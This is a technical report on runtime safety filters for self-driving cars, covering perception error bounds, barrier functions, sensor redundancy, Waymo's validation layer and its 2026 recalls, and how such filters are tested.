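The threshold needs careful tuning. At the single-direction junction, raising it from 0.9 to 1.0 cut the number of lawful runs from 96 to 35, because many legal trajectories score exactly 1 and REDriver began to repair them. The researchers picked the best of 13 settings using the same scenarios they report results on, so REDriver might do less well at a new junction. A check takes less than 2.5 milliseconds on average, so speed is not a problem.

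### Formulas drafted by language models

Translating laws by hand is slow, so researchers have turned to language models. *TR2MTL* (2024) drafts formulas in metric temporal logic from German traffic law and the Vienna Convention, the treaty behind many national traffic codes. It used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, according to *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025). Current models are far more capable. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) derives requirements for particular driving scenarios from traffic laws. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses drafted formulas to create dangerous test scenes.

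Testing is a sensible first use for formulas drafted by a model, because a mistake there wastes an engineer's time, while one in a filter can stop a car in traffic. A draft can also be well-formed logic and still turn a permission into a duty, as LawBreaker's hand-written formula did. Maierhofer and colleagues guard against such mistakes by first restating each law in precise, ordinary language, which lawyers can check before anyone writes a formula. The same step would work for a model's drafts.

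### What a small rule set leaves out

A demonstration with five or ten rules is small, even for research. NuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules in a limited operating area. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering Massachusetts or Singapore completely would take about 200, including a rule against scaring farm animals. Two hundred rules form 19,900 pairs that might conflict. Sorting the rules into about a dozen priority groups, as nuTonomy proposed, makes the ranking manageable, but somebody still has to resolve conflicts within each group. According to Mehdipour and colleagues, establishing whether a set of traffic rules is complete and free of contradictions is an open problem.

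The missing rules also tend to be the difficult ones. Following distance and speed are easy to write as formulas because they depend on a few measured numbers. But a demonstration that covers only these two leaves out mistakes that caused more car accidents in Germany in 2019, according to figures that Maierhofer and colleagues cite. Too short a distance caused 16.1% of accidents and inappropriate speed 10.8%, while mistakes over priority caused 17.6% and mistakes in turning, reversing, making U-turns and pulling out caused 18.9%.

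Even the five intersection rules leave out pedestrians, cyclists, buses, trams and police officers, and assume the car has a clear view. If an officer waves traffic through a red light, a filter that enforces only these rules will keep the car stopped.

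## What a filter can guarantee when its sensors are wrong

A filter checks a plan against an estimate of the road. If that estimate is wrong, the filter can approve an unsafe plan even if it contains every traffic rule and every rule is correct.

### Four kinds of error

Perception software can miss an object, misjudge its position or speed, or mislabel it, for example by reading a red light as green. It can also describe each object well enough and still not recognise the situation, such as a construction zone where the painted lanes no longer apply. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* lists the first three errors and adds "ghosts", detections of nonexistent objects that cause false interventions.

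These errors need different remedies. Keeping a greater distance helps if the software has misplaced a pedestrian by a metre, but not if the pedestrian is missing from the object list. One error can also cause another, as in Tempe, where changes to the pedestrian's label led Uber's software to mispredict her path.

### How a small error uses up the margin

In the RSS example, two cars travel at 30 m/s, both can brake at 8 m/s², and the follower needs a gap of 21 metres. If the leader is actually travelling at 28 m/s but the follower's software measures 30, the leader would stop about 7 metres sooner than the filter calculates, so the follower needs 28 metres. If the gap stays at 21 metres and the leader brakes hard, the follower can hit the leader at a closing speed of 7.5 m/s, even though it correctly passed every check.

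Distance errors matter just as much. The same follower needs a gap of 77 metres behind a stationary car. If its software overestimates distance by 10%, the true gap is 70 metres when the filter measures 77. In the worst case that RSS covers, the follower then hits the stationary car at nearly 11 m/s (24 mph), because a braking car loses much of its speed in the last few metres.

Mobileye's researchers considered an error of 10% achievable at long range with reasonably priced sensors, but thought it unrealistic to expect accuracy within 10 centimetres at 150 metres. They also show that a smaller error can matter more if it is sideways. A car travelling at 30 m/s has to start braking at 3 m/s² if it sees a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead in its lane, but can carry on if the vehicle is on the roadside. The two positions might be only 5 metres apart, so mistaking one for the other would be an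 error of about 3% of the distance. The researchers therefore want sideways position measured relative to the lane instead of the car.

The simplest remedy is a wider margin. To allow for both the 2 m/s speed error and the 10% distance error, the follower must keep a measured gap of 31 metres instead of 21. There is usually room for a wider margin along the road, but much less between cars in neighbouring lanes.

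### Barrier functions that allow for a known error

A control barrier function limits how fast a safety margin $h$ may shrink. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, changed the condition so that it still works when the filter has only an estimate $\hat x$ of the true state. In simplified form, the filter permits a command $u$ only if

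$$\dot h(\hat x,u) - \epsilon\,(c_1 + c_2\|u\|) \ge -\gamma\, h(\hat x).$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest possible error in the estimate, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ measure how sensitive the condition is to such errors. Stronger commands can need a larger allowance because their effects are also less certain.

In the earlier example, the car was doing 25 m/s, 50 metres behind a leader doing 20 m/s, and with perfect measurements the filter required braking at 1.39 m/s². If the measured distance could be wrong by 2 metres and the leader's speed by 1 m/s, the worst case requires 2.5 m/s². The car therefore brakes almost twice as hard, although the extra braking is usually unnecessary.

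Dean and colleagues proved that the true state stays safe if the error never exceeds $\epsilon$ and a permitted command always exists. If the error is large enough, there may be no such command. Engineers often relax the safety condition in that case so that the filter still returns a command, but the filter then no longer guarantees safety.

The team tested the method on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that balances itself, using a model that estimated its position and tilt from camera images. An ordinary barrier filter let the Segway leave the safe set, while the robust one kept it inside. The robust filter assumed a maximum error of 0.2, but the largest error in its run was 0.201. The excess is tiny, but it shows how easily a learned model can break the assumption behind the proof. *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) later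 demonstrated the approach on a real Segway with a stereo camera.

Another version, in *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025), keeps the original guarantee for small errors. For larger errors, it guarantees only that the vehicle stays within an enlarged set, so the vehicle may go somewhat past the intended limit. Higher settings strengthen the guarantee, but settings that are too high make the commands change abruptly in response to tiny changes in the estimate.

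A filter can instead require one command that is safe for every state the vehicle might be in. This can make it indecisive. If an obstacle might be slightly to the left or slightly to the right, steering either way is wrong in one of the two cases. Rober, Jia and How (2026), in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, compared the options on a simulated drone flying around an obstacle. These are results from 1,000 flights each with fairly large errors:

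| Filter | Collisions | Ran out of time | Computing time per step |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary barrier function | 17.7% | 0% | 0.5 ms |
| Adaptive margin around the estimate | 15.7% | 0% | 0.5 ms |
| One command safe for every possible state | 0% | 2.0% | 45.3 ms |
| Worst case for the drone's motion only | 0% | 0% | 2.3 ms |
| Learned version of the same | 0% | 0% | 0.6 ms |

The last two are the team's own designs. The first uses the worst case for how the margin will change by itself but treats the estimate as correct when calculating a command's effect, so it needs a further check that each command is safe. The learned version has no formal guarantee.

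A four-legged robot whose position estimate drifted by up to 18% collided in three of ten trials with the ordinary filter and in none with the learned one. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since a filter that fails one time in five would pass ten trials in a row about 11% of the time. The team had also set the error bound to cover both the drift and an offset it had added itself, whereas the size of a car's sensor errors in traffic isn't known in advance.

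### Error bounds taken from data

Nobody can derive the largest possible error of a neural network that reads camera images, so engineers estimate a bound from recordings, for example with conformal prediction. Suppose they compare the software's distance estimates with the true distances in 1,000 scenes, and 95% of the errors are below 1.5 metres. The error in a new scene will then be below roughly 1.5 metres with 95% probability, provided that the scene comes from the same mix of conditions.

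*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) builds a filter on this idea and applies it to a system that guides aircraft along taxiways. The method calculates a set of states that contains the true state with a chosen probability, and the filter accepts an action only if it is allowed in every state in the set.

If a car makes ten estimates a second, the error would exceed a 95% bound every two seconds on average. If the state has 13 variables with separate 95% bounds and independent errors, all 13 bounds hold at once only 51% of the time. Engineers can require a much higher probability for the whole state, but this makes the bounds wider and takes more data.

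*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that the excess caution from loose error bounds builds up with every step a method predicts ahead. Perception errors also vary with the situation, so a bound that depends on the state can be tighter where the software is accurate. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) instead uses prediction errors observed during operation to adjust when a learned filter takes over. This should help when conditions change gradually, such as at dusk, but the filter can adjust to an error only after it has occurred.

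### A separate sensing channel for the filter

These bounds on position don't help if an object is missing from the list of detected objects, so the filter also needs its own way to detect obstacles. *Perception Simplex* (2022) describes a design that runs a conventional lidar detector alongside the learned perception software. Bansal and colleagues' braking fallback builds on this design. The detector checks only whether something is there, so it can't correct a wrong label.

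Bansal and colleagues show that the algorithm is guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height $y$ at distance $x$ if $y \ge kx + b$, where $k$ and $b$ depend on the lidar and the algorithm. The distance at which detection becomes certain limits how fast the car can drive and still stop in time. The guarantee is weakest for low objects, such as the pedestrian lying in front of Cruise's car. It holds only if the lidar works and obstacles are stationary or moving away.

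Bansal and colleagues prove that the safety layer loses its guarantee if it uses the output of a learned component that also feeds the main obstacle detector. A failure in that component can cause errors in both. They let the safety layer use lane markings because their obstacle detector doesn't depend on them.

### Mobileye's route to one failure in a billion hours

Mobileye's researchers rely on separate channels for a much bigger claim. They want sensing errors to cause at most $10^{-9}$ accidents per hour, one-thousandth of the fatal accident rate they give for human drivers. Testing this directly would take more than a billion hours of recordings, about a year of driving by 3.3 million cars.

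They propose three sensing subsystems based on different technologies. Each judges whether the situation is dangerous, and the car goes with the majority, so at least two have to be wrong at the same time. Suppose each subsystem misses a danger with probability at most $p$ per hour, and reports a false one with probability at most $p$. Suppose also that two subsystems make the same kind of error together at most $c$ times as often as they would if their errors were independent. The probability that the majority is wrong is then at most

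$$6cp^2.$$

With $c = 1$, the target requires $p$ to be about $1.3 \times 10^{-5}$, or one error of each kind in 77,000 hours. Engineers can check this by testing each subsystem separately on recordings totaling on the order of $10^5$ hours. They can also reuse the recordings after a software update, because human drivers made them and the planner did not affect what happened.

The mathematics is correct, but the result depends on the value of $c$. The paper supports a low value with a physical argument. Bad weather affects cameras but not radar, while stray metal objects can fool radar but not cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but a camera is likely to miss objects while lidar may report objects that aren't there, so they would make different kinds of error. The argument is plausible, but the paper gives no measurements.

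Subsystems that fail independently in any given weather can still fail together more often over a year than independence would predict. Suppose all their errors occur in the worst 1% of hours. During those hours, each fails at 100 times its average rate, so two fail together 10,000 times as often as their average rates would predict. Averaged over the year, joint failures are 100 times as common as predicted. The bound rises from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-7}$ per hour, although each subsystem would still pass its own test.

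### Testing for independence

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, calculated how much correlation such an argument can tolerate. If two subsystems each fail with a small probability $p$ and their errors have correlation $\rho$, they fail together with probability of about

$$\rho p + p^2.$$

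When $p$ is small, the first term dominates unless $\rho$ is just as small. With a correlation of 0.01, the bound in Mobileye's example rises to about $7.8 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour, only slightly below the $10^{-6}$ that its researchers give for human drivers.

Correlation between subsystems also sharply increases the amount of test data needed. In the most favourable scenario that Gottschalk and colleagues consider, showing directly that perception is much safer than a human driver takes 1.5 trillion labelled images. Two independent subsystems would reduce this to 52 million, but a correlation of 0.01 raises it to 37 billion. Showing that the correlation is low enough takes about as many images as the direct test, so engineers can't use data alone to justify testing with fewer images.

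The team also found that two neural networks trained on separate images had an error correlation of about 0.58 on handwritten letters and 0.65 on small photographs. Changing the network's design made almost no difference. When five networks each received an image of a digit from a different angle, as a rough imitation of different sensors, the average correlation fell to about 0.25.

These experiments show that separate training is not enough to make errors independent. They don't refute Mobileye's argument, because they use toy problems in which the networks are wrong far more often than a car's sensors could be, and because camera, lidar and radar differ much more than two views of a digit. But Mobileye's figure of $10^5$ hours depends on far more independence than anyone could confirm with that much data.

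### Why retrying defeats a good checker

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, put numbers on the risk of letting a planner retry. They consider a checker that wrongly admits any given unsafe proposal 5% of the time. Suppose every proposal is unsafe, and the planner submits them in turn until the checker admits one. If the checker's errors are independent, the probability that it admits at least one of $k$ proposals is

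$$1 - 0.95^k.$$

That probability is 0.40 for 10 proposals and 0.92 for 50 if the checker's errors are independent. Even a planner that isn't malicious can create this risk, because many planners routinely generate dozens of candidates. Retrying adds no risk if the checker makes the same error on every proposal, but the probability for 10 proposals rises to 0.50 if its errors never coincide.

The fix is to certify a whole set of actions at once. The filter works out which states the car could be in, given its sensor data, and admits only actions that are safe in all of them. If the distance to an obstacle is somewhere between 45 and 55 metres, for example, the filter calculates the maximum acceleration that is safe at 45 metres. No proposal above that limit will pass, however many the planner submits. An unsafe action can get through only if the true distance is below 45 metres.

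Wan and colleagues prove that the highest risk any planner can create is determined by the probability that the certified set contains an unsafe action. A filter that limits this probability therefore limits the risk from every planner, and no weaker condition does. RSS and barrier functions already produce certified sets when they turn measurements into a limit on acceleration. If that calculation is exact, all the statistical risk comes from the state estimate, apart from any remaining risk in the fallback and the car model.

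This supports replacing the planner without verifying the filter again, but only if the planner cannot bypass the filter and the filter does not relax its check because the planner reports high confidence. The bounds on the state must also hold for the whole trip, whatever the planner does. Conformal bounds calibrated on one planner's driving don't automatically meet this last condition, because a new planner may take the car into situations where the sensors are less accurate.

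### When two situations look the same

Suppose low sun hides a pedestrian on the road ahead, and the sensor data look much as they would on an empty road. Continuing at 45 mph is safe on the empty road but not with the pedestrian there. Wan and colleagues prove that any filter facing such a choice must satisfy

$$\bar\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1.$$

Here $\bar\alpha$ is the highest acceptable probability that the filter allows an unsafe action when the pedestrian is there, and $\beta$ is the highest acceptable probability that it stops the car from continuing when the road is empty. The term $\delta$ measures how well the sensor data distinguish the two situations, from 0 if the data look identical in both to 1 if the filter can always tell them apart.

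If the two situations look identical, the filter has to treat them the same way, so it can't reliably refuse the action when it is unsafe and still usually admit it when it is safe. Better data relax this limit only in proportion to how well they distinguish the situations. With $\delta = 0.9$, a filter that may wrongly admit the action once in 1,000 times must be allowed to prevent the car from continuing in about 10% of the cases when the road is empty.

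The proof is that the filter's decision depends only on its data, so the probability that it admits the action can differ between the two situations by at most $\delta$. This limit holds for any decision rule and any amount of computing power.

The car can still drive safely by slowing to a speed that is safe in both situations, or by handing over to a fallback that is safe in both. Engineers can also rule out one situation in advance, such as by using the car only on roads that pedestrians can't reach. RSS does this by letting the car assume that the child hidden between parked cars won't run out. A better-placed sensor might see the child sooner, but improving the filter wouldn't help if it used the same data.

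## Safety layers in vehicles on the road today

Companies that run driverless cars publish much less about their safety filters than researchers do. Waymo, whose robotaxis give over half a million rides a week, has described its filter in two blog posts. Its 2026 recalls give more detail, but about errors in the driving system as a whole.

### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo's cars drive with a large learned model. One part combines camera, lidar and radar data to identify objects and provide other information about the scene. A second part, a vision-language model trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes from camera images. For example, if a vehicle ahead is on fire, this part can prompt the car to turn around even if the lane beside the fire is clear. A decoder uses the outputs of both parts to predict what other road users will do and to propose trajectories.

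Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) describes a "separate and rigorous onboard validation layer" that verifies the trajectories that the company's driving model generates. This check is easier because the model also produces a structured description of the scene, including objects and the road layout, which the layer can compare with a trajectory. A network that turned camera images straight into steering commands might not provide such a description.

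A second post, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026), calls the layer AI-based and says it checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, using techniques such as reinforcement learning. If a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer acts as a "hard backstop".

The checks resemble those in SafetyNet, but SafetyNet's were hand-written rules. Using AI in the layer may help it judge complicated scenes, but could make it harder to verify. If the learned parts only help to describe the scene, and a fixed rule makes the final decision, engineers could still prove properties of that rule. If a network makes the decision, verifying the filter could be almost as hard as verifying the planner. Waymo hasn't said which design it uses.

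It is also unclear how independent the layer is. Waymo calls it independent in the second post, but in the first it says the decoder that generates trajectories also generates "signals for trajectory validation". The layer therefore seems to get some of its information from the model it checks. Waymo doesn't say whether the layer has its own obstacle detector, as Bansal and colleagues' safety layer did.

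Waymo also doesn't say what the car does after the layer rejects a trajectory, which traffic laws the layer covers, or how often it intervenes. Without an intervention rate like SafetyNet's, outsiders can't tell whether Waymo's layer acts only in emergencies or regularly during normal driving.

Neither post claims a formal proof. The first describes demonstrably safe AI as AI whose safety is "proven, not just promised", but its evidence is driving experience, simulation and evaluation. This evidence covers the whole car, so it can't show how much the filter contributes.

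### NVIDIA, Mobileye, Zoox and Aurora

NVIDIA's DRIVE AV software debuted in the Mercedes-Benz CLA as a "Level 2++" system, an industry label for advanced driver assistance. The driver has to supervise it and take over when necessary, so the car still has a fallback if the software fails to intervene, which a robotaxi might not. The design runs a conventional safety stack in parallel with a learned driving model. In its product description, NVIDIA says only that the architecture "combines classical perception with end-to-end AI models".

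This could provide the separate sensing channel that a filter needs, if the conventional software detects obstacles without relying on the learned model. How much it helps also depends on which one the car follows when the two disagree. NVIDIA introduced its wider safety system, Halos, in March 2025, and says it includes an "advanced algorithmic safety layer". The introduction to NVIDIA's safety report does not explain how that layer decides what to reject, or whether it uses the company's Safety Force Field, but it recommends adding guardrails and good uncertainty estimates to generative AI systems.

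Other companies check different things. Mobileye designed RSS, whose assumptions are public, to limit what its planner may do. Zoox has described a collision-avoidance system that runs alongside its main driving software and looks for obstacles in the vehicle's path. Aurora, which develops driverless lorries, combines learned models with rules that the lorry must always obey, which it calls invariants. Unlike the invariants in a machine-checked proof, these are requirements, and stating them doesn't prove that the lorry will always meet them.

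### The argument over end-to-end driving

Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing "end-to-end" networks that process raw sensor data and directly output steering commands, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*. The companies say these systems can reason like humans. NVIDIA similarly argues that what it calls AV 2.0, which uses a single model, avoids overcomplicated chains of software and copes better with real-world situations.

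Waymo accepts part of this argument. It used to have separate models for tasks such as detecting pedestrians and reading traffic lights, but found the collection impossible to maintain as it grew. It now prefers fewer, larger models, partly because they learn from data what matters instead of relying on "brittle human priors". An object list can leave out something important, such as the depth of water on a road or an officer's wave, because no engineer thought to include it. A network that works from the original images may learn what these mean.

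Waymo objects to removing the structured description and the separate check altogether. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios that even the best AI models hallucinate, and that a car, unlike a chatbot, can't reload after a bad answer. Waymo tried pure end-to-end systems and concluded that they did not meet its safety standard at its scale of operation, but it gives no figures from those trials. Axios points out that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt would favour Waymo because of its long head start in testing and real-world data.

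An end-to-end planner can have a filter. If the network outputs trajectories, the filter can check them as SafetyNet did. If it outputs only steering and braking commands, the filter first has to predict where each command will take the car. In both cases, the filter needs its own description of the road. The label "end-to-end" therefore doesn't show whether Tesla, Wayve or Waabi use a safety layer, or how good it is. The disagreement is about whether a car needs a description of the road that something other than the planner can check.

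### Waymo's recalls in 2026

Waymo issued two recalls in spring and early summer and two more on 19 November. All four concern the driving system, and none required a workshop visit. Waymo had issued its recall over school buses the previous December.

| Recall | Systems | Problem | Remedy |
|---|---:|---|---|
| 26E026 (May) | 3,791 | Slowing for a flooded lane on a faster road, but not stopping | Tighter weather limits and map changes, with a final fix to follow |
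| 26E035 (June) | 3,871 | Entering freeway construction zones and driving at speed | New software by 29 June |
| 26E086 (November) | 4,488 | Entering closed freeway lanes and continuing | No driverless freeway trips, with a final fix to follow |
| 26E087 (November) | 4,488 | Setting off at an intersection although an officer had signalled to stop | New software by 6 November |

The flood recall followed an incident on 20 April in San Antonio, where an empty Waymo car came to an impassable stretch of water on a road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. Waymo does not explain in the filing why the car failed to stop. On the day of the incident, Waymo barred its cars from more places and weather conditions in which they were likely to encounter flooded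 higher-speed roads.

NHTSA acknowledged the recall on 11 May in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) and required an amended report because Waymo had not yet supplied a final remedy. The restrictions were apparently not enough. Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas that month because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

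NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the two groups of incidents that the construction-zone recall covers. In Phoenix, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a lane closure and into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. A passenger whose car drove through a construction zone that month told CBS News that the car sped up despite the signs, the lights and police in the distance.

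Twelve of these thirteen incidents happened on just two days. Human drivers also misread closures, but robotaxis in a fleet run the same software, so if one misreads a closure, the next may well misread it too. Stopping the rest of the fleet quickly after a first mistake can therefore matter as much as correcting the software later.

Waymo says that in these incidents its cars gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first is a mistake in ranking priorities, like the one that led its cars to drive past school buses. The second is a mistake in perception, which no ranking can correct. The new software addressed both mistakes. It also makes a car slow down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, which is sensible when the sensor data fit both an open lane and a closed one.

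Waymo began installing the software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. But between 1 October and 6 November, its cars were involved in eight more incidents with closed freeway lanes, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) later cited two of these incidents. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

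Also on 6 November, Waymo tightened the conditions for freeway driving to keep its cars out of closed lanes, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an article on the recall in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. Three days later, three more cars drove into a construction area marked with cones. Waymo added further restrictions on 10 and 11 November.

On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all of the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The agency noted that the latest incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action over the May incidents. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets the same day. It continued testing on freeways with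 trained staff behind the wheel. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the eleven incidents.

The ban will last until Waymo shows that its corrections work. The DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Waymo was still working on a final remedy on 30 November, Rivers reported.

Nobody has published how often cars entered closed lanes per freeway mile before and after the June software, so the incidents don't show that it was useless. The number of vehicles affected had also grown, and freeway service had expanded to Austin in September. But the software clearly left a hazard serious enough for a regulator to act. The restrictions of 6 November also show how hard it is to exclude only the dangerous part of an operational design domain. Keeping a car away from closed lanes requires knowing where they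 are, and road crews and police can close a lane without notice. A ban on all freeways is much easier to enforce because maps show where the freeways are.

### An officer's signal that the car forgot

The other November recall stems from a crash on 8 May. A police officer directing traffic at an intersection signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it stopped at the line. Cross traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors. When the intersection appeared clear, the car set off and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction, according to *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, a summary of the filing by the Italian news site TecnoAndroid. Tiền Phong reports that Waymo found its software did not reliably obey an officer's command while the officer was out of sight. The company identified no other collision with this cause.

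A crash report that Waymo submitted to NHTSA (2026) probably describes the same event, though the public copy hides the exact date. In May, a Waymo car travelling at 8 mph collided with another vehicle at an Austin intersection where police were directing traffic. The other driver was following an officer's directions. Nobody reported an injury, but both vehicles needed towing. Waymo wrote that its car stopped and then "after cross traffic cleared, proceeded into the intersection", but did not mention that an officer had told the car to stop. If this is the same crash, the report alone would not have revealed the fault behind the recall.

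Waymo began sending out the corrected software in mid-September, four months after the crash. It completed the update on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

A deputy police chief in San Francisco told the Police Executive Research Forum, an organisation for police leaders, that robotaxis have "tremendous trouble dealing with human traffic control". In July 2026 NHTSA's administrator warned developers of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders, according to CarPro's *NHTSA To Driverless Cars* (2026). In its August post, Waymo uses an officer's hand signals to explain why its cars need a vision-language model, but says such models are too slow for real-time control and only give the driving software hints.

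### What a collision check would miss

Waymo does not mention its validation layer in its filings on flooded roads and construction zones, and the published accounts of the November recalls don't describe the layer's role, so it is unclear from these sources whether the layer approved the trajectories. The filings and accounts still show which dangers a filter would miss if it checked only for collisions with detected objects.

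A collision check passes a trajectory through flood water because the trajectory overlaps with no vehicle or pedestrian. The filter could treat the edge of the water as a wall and check the stopping distance, but it is hard to distinguish dangerous water from a puddle. Stopping for every puddle would cause false interventions in fast traffic, but waiting until the danger was certain would let the car drive into the flood.

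Entering a closed freeway lane causes no predicted collision if the gap between two cones is wide enough and nobody is in the way. But a worker could then step out from behind a lorry. If this happens 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 65 mph, the car hits the worker at about 37 mph even if it brakes immediately at 7 m/s², because it needs 60 metres to stop. A filter can reasonably assume that nobody will step out on an open freeway, but not in a construction zone. It has to recognise the zone before it can use the right assumptions, so it can fail if it mistakes the type of road, even if it detects every visible object correctly.

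The highway patrol incident is similar. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, patrol cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, often so that a crew can clear debris or an accident further on. This keeps the road ahead of them empty, so a filter that measures only gaps and speeds would treat overtaking as safe. A traffic-law check could reject the manoeuvre, but only if the software recognised what the patrol cars were doing.

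At the intersection in May, a check for visible obstacles would have found nothing wrong when the car set off. A more cautious collision check might have helped, by assuming that a vehicle could come out from behind the obstruction. But the car would still have been disobeying the officer. To prevent that, the software needs a rule about the past, which is easy to write in temporal logic:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(s \rightarrow (\neg c \;\mathbf{U}\; r)\big).$$

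Here $s$ means an officer signals the car to stop, $c$ means the car crosses the line, and $r$ means the officer waves it on. $\mathbf{U}$ means "until", so after any stop signal the car must not cross the line until the officer waves it on. A filter that checks only current quantities, as RSS does, could enforce this rule only if the signal stayed in the car's description of the scene after the officer disappeared from view.

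Even this rule is incomplete, because the car will wait at the line indefinitely if the officer leaves without waving it on. Someone has to decide when the command expires or let remote staff release the car. Remote staff can make mistakes too, as the school-bus incident in Austin showed.

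## Testing a safety filter before release

Suppose a team writes a filter with five override rules and tests it in 50 scenarios, such as the car ahead braking, a pedestrian stepping onto a crosswalk, or a light turning red. If the filter passes all 50, the team has good reason to continue the project, but only weak grounds for letting the filter control a car on a public road.

### What 50 passes show

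If the filter fails each scenario with probability $p$ and the trials are independent, it passes $n$ of them in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce a perfect record 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a safety filter passes every one of n independent tests, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate at about 3/n. After 50 tests, that limit is about 6% if the filter passes them all and about 9% if it fails one. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a failure.

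The 6% limit applies only to scenarios like the ones the team chose. People tend to choose situations they have already thought of and written rules for. If the 50 scenarios are really five situations at ten speeds each, they may provide little more evidence than five independent trials, for which the exact limit is 45%. The evidence also weakens if the team adjusts a threshold after a failure and reruns the same scenarios. REDriver's developers did something similar when they picked the best of 13 settings on the same scenarios they reported.

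To turn a failure rate per scenario into a risk on the road, the team also needs to know how often such scenarios occur. If they occur once per 1,000 miles, a 6% failure rate means about one failure every 17,000 miles.

### Replaying recorded drives

An easy next step is to run the filter on recordings of ordinary driving and note each time it would have acted. Nearly all ordinary driving is safe, so this is a good way to find false interventions. The team can also run the old and new versions of the filter on the same data. Pek and Althoff checked their Munich drives this way and found that their prediction tool lacked right-of-way rules.

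Replay becomes misleading once the filter changes the car's motion. Suppose the recorded car was travelling at 15 m/s with another car 15 metres behind at the same speed, and the filter now brakes at 6 m/s². In the replay, the car behind keeps its recorded speed because the car in front did not brake in the original drive. After 2.2 seconds it hits the filtered car at a relative speed of 13 m/s, although a real driver might have braked in time.

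Replay can also hide problems. A pedestrian who waited at the kerb because the car was coming fast will still wait in the replay after the filter has slowed the car, whereas a real pedestrian might start to cross. The recorded sensor data also stop matching the car's position. After two seconds of braking at 6 m/s², the car is 12 metres behind the place where its cameras took the recorded pictures.

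Mobileye's plan to reuse recordings after software updates avoids these problems because it tests only sensing. The problems still apply to testing a filter, which is meant to change how the car drives.

### Closed-loop simulation and the search for failures

In closed-loop simulation, other road users react to the car, so the team can see what happens after the filter intervenes. The result depends on how the simulated people behave. In the example above, if both cars brake at 6 m/s², the follower avoids a crash only if it starts braking within one second. The filter's hard braking would look harmless if simulated drivers always reacted in half a second, but would lead to a crash every time if they took a second and a half.

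The simulator therefore needs testing too. The team can compare the simulated drivers' reaction times with those in recorded traffic, and simulated braking distances with track measurements. Regulators have begun to require this. The EU's 2022 rules on automated driving, published on EUR-Lex, include criteria for judging results from virtual test tools. UN News reports that the new UN rules require manufacturers' test environments to meet strict credibility criteria.

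Simulation also lets a team test scenarios beyond those it picked by hand. The team can build a catalogue from crash statistics and recorded traffic, then vary the speeds, distances and timings in each entry. This covers known dangers systematically, but the catalogue can't include dangers nobody has recorded or imagined. Alternatively, the team can have a program search for failures.

Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia (2021), in *Safety in Autonomous Driving*, describe a search for safety violations in a real self-driving system. A pedestrian starts to cross in front of the car, hesitates for one to three seconds and walks on. The search program varied the delay before the pedestrian set off, the distance walked before hesitating and the length of the hesitation. It found several dozen safety violations in over 1,000 simulated tests. The researchers then sorted the combinations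 of these three values into clearly safe, clearly unsafe and marginal regions, and picked tests from several regions to repeat on a track with a real car and a robotic dummy.

The track runs broadly agreed with the simulation. Several were unsafe, and in one the car hit the dummy. But the car's path on the track differed significantly from the simulated one, so the simulation was more useful for finding dangerous situations than for predicting exactly what the car would do in them. A filter that passes a simulated test by half a metre could easily fail it on the track.

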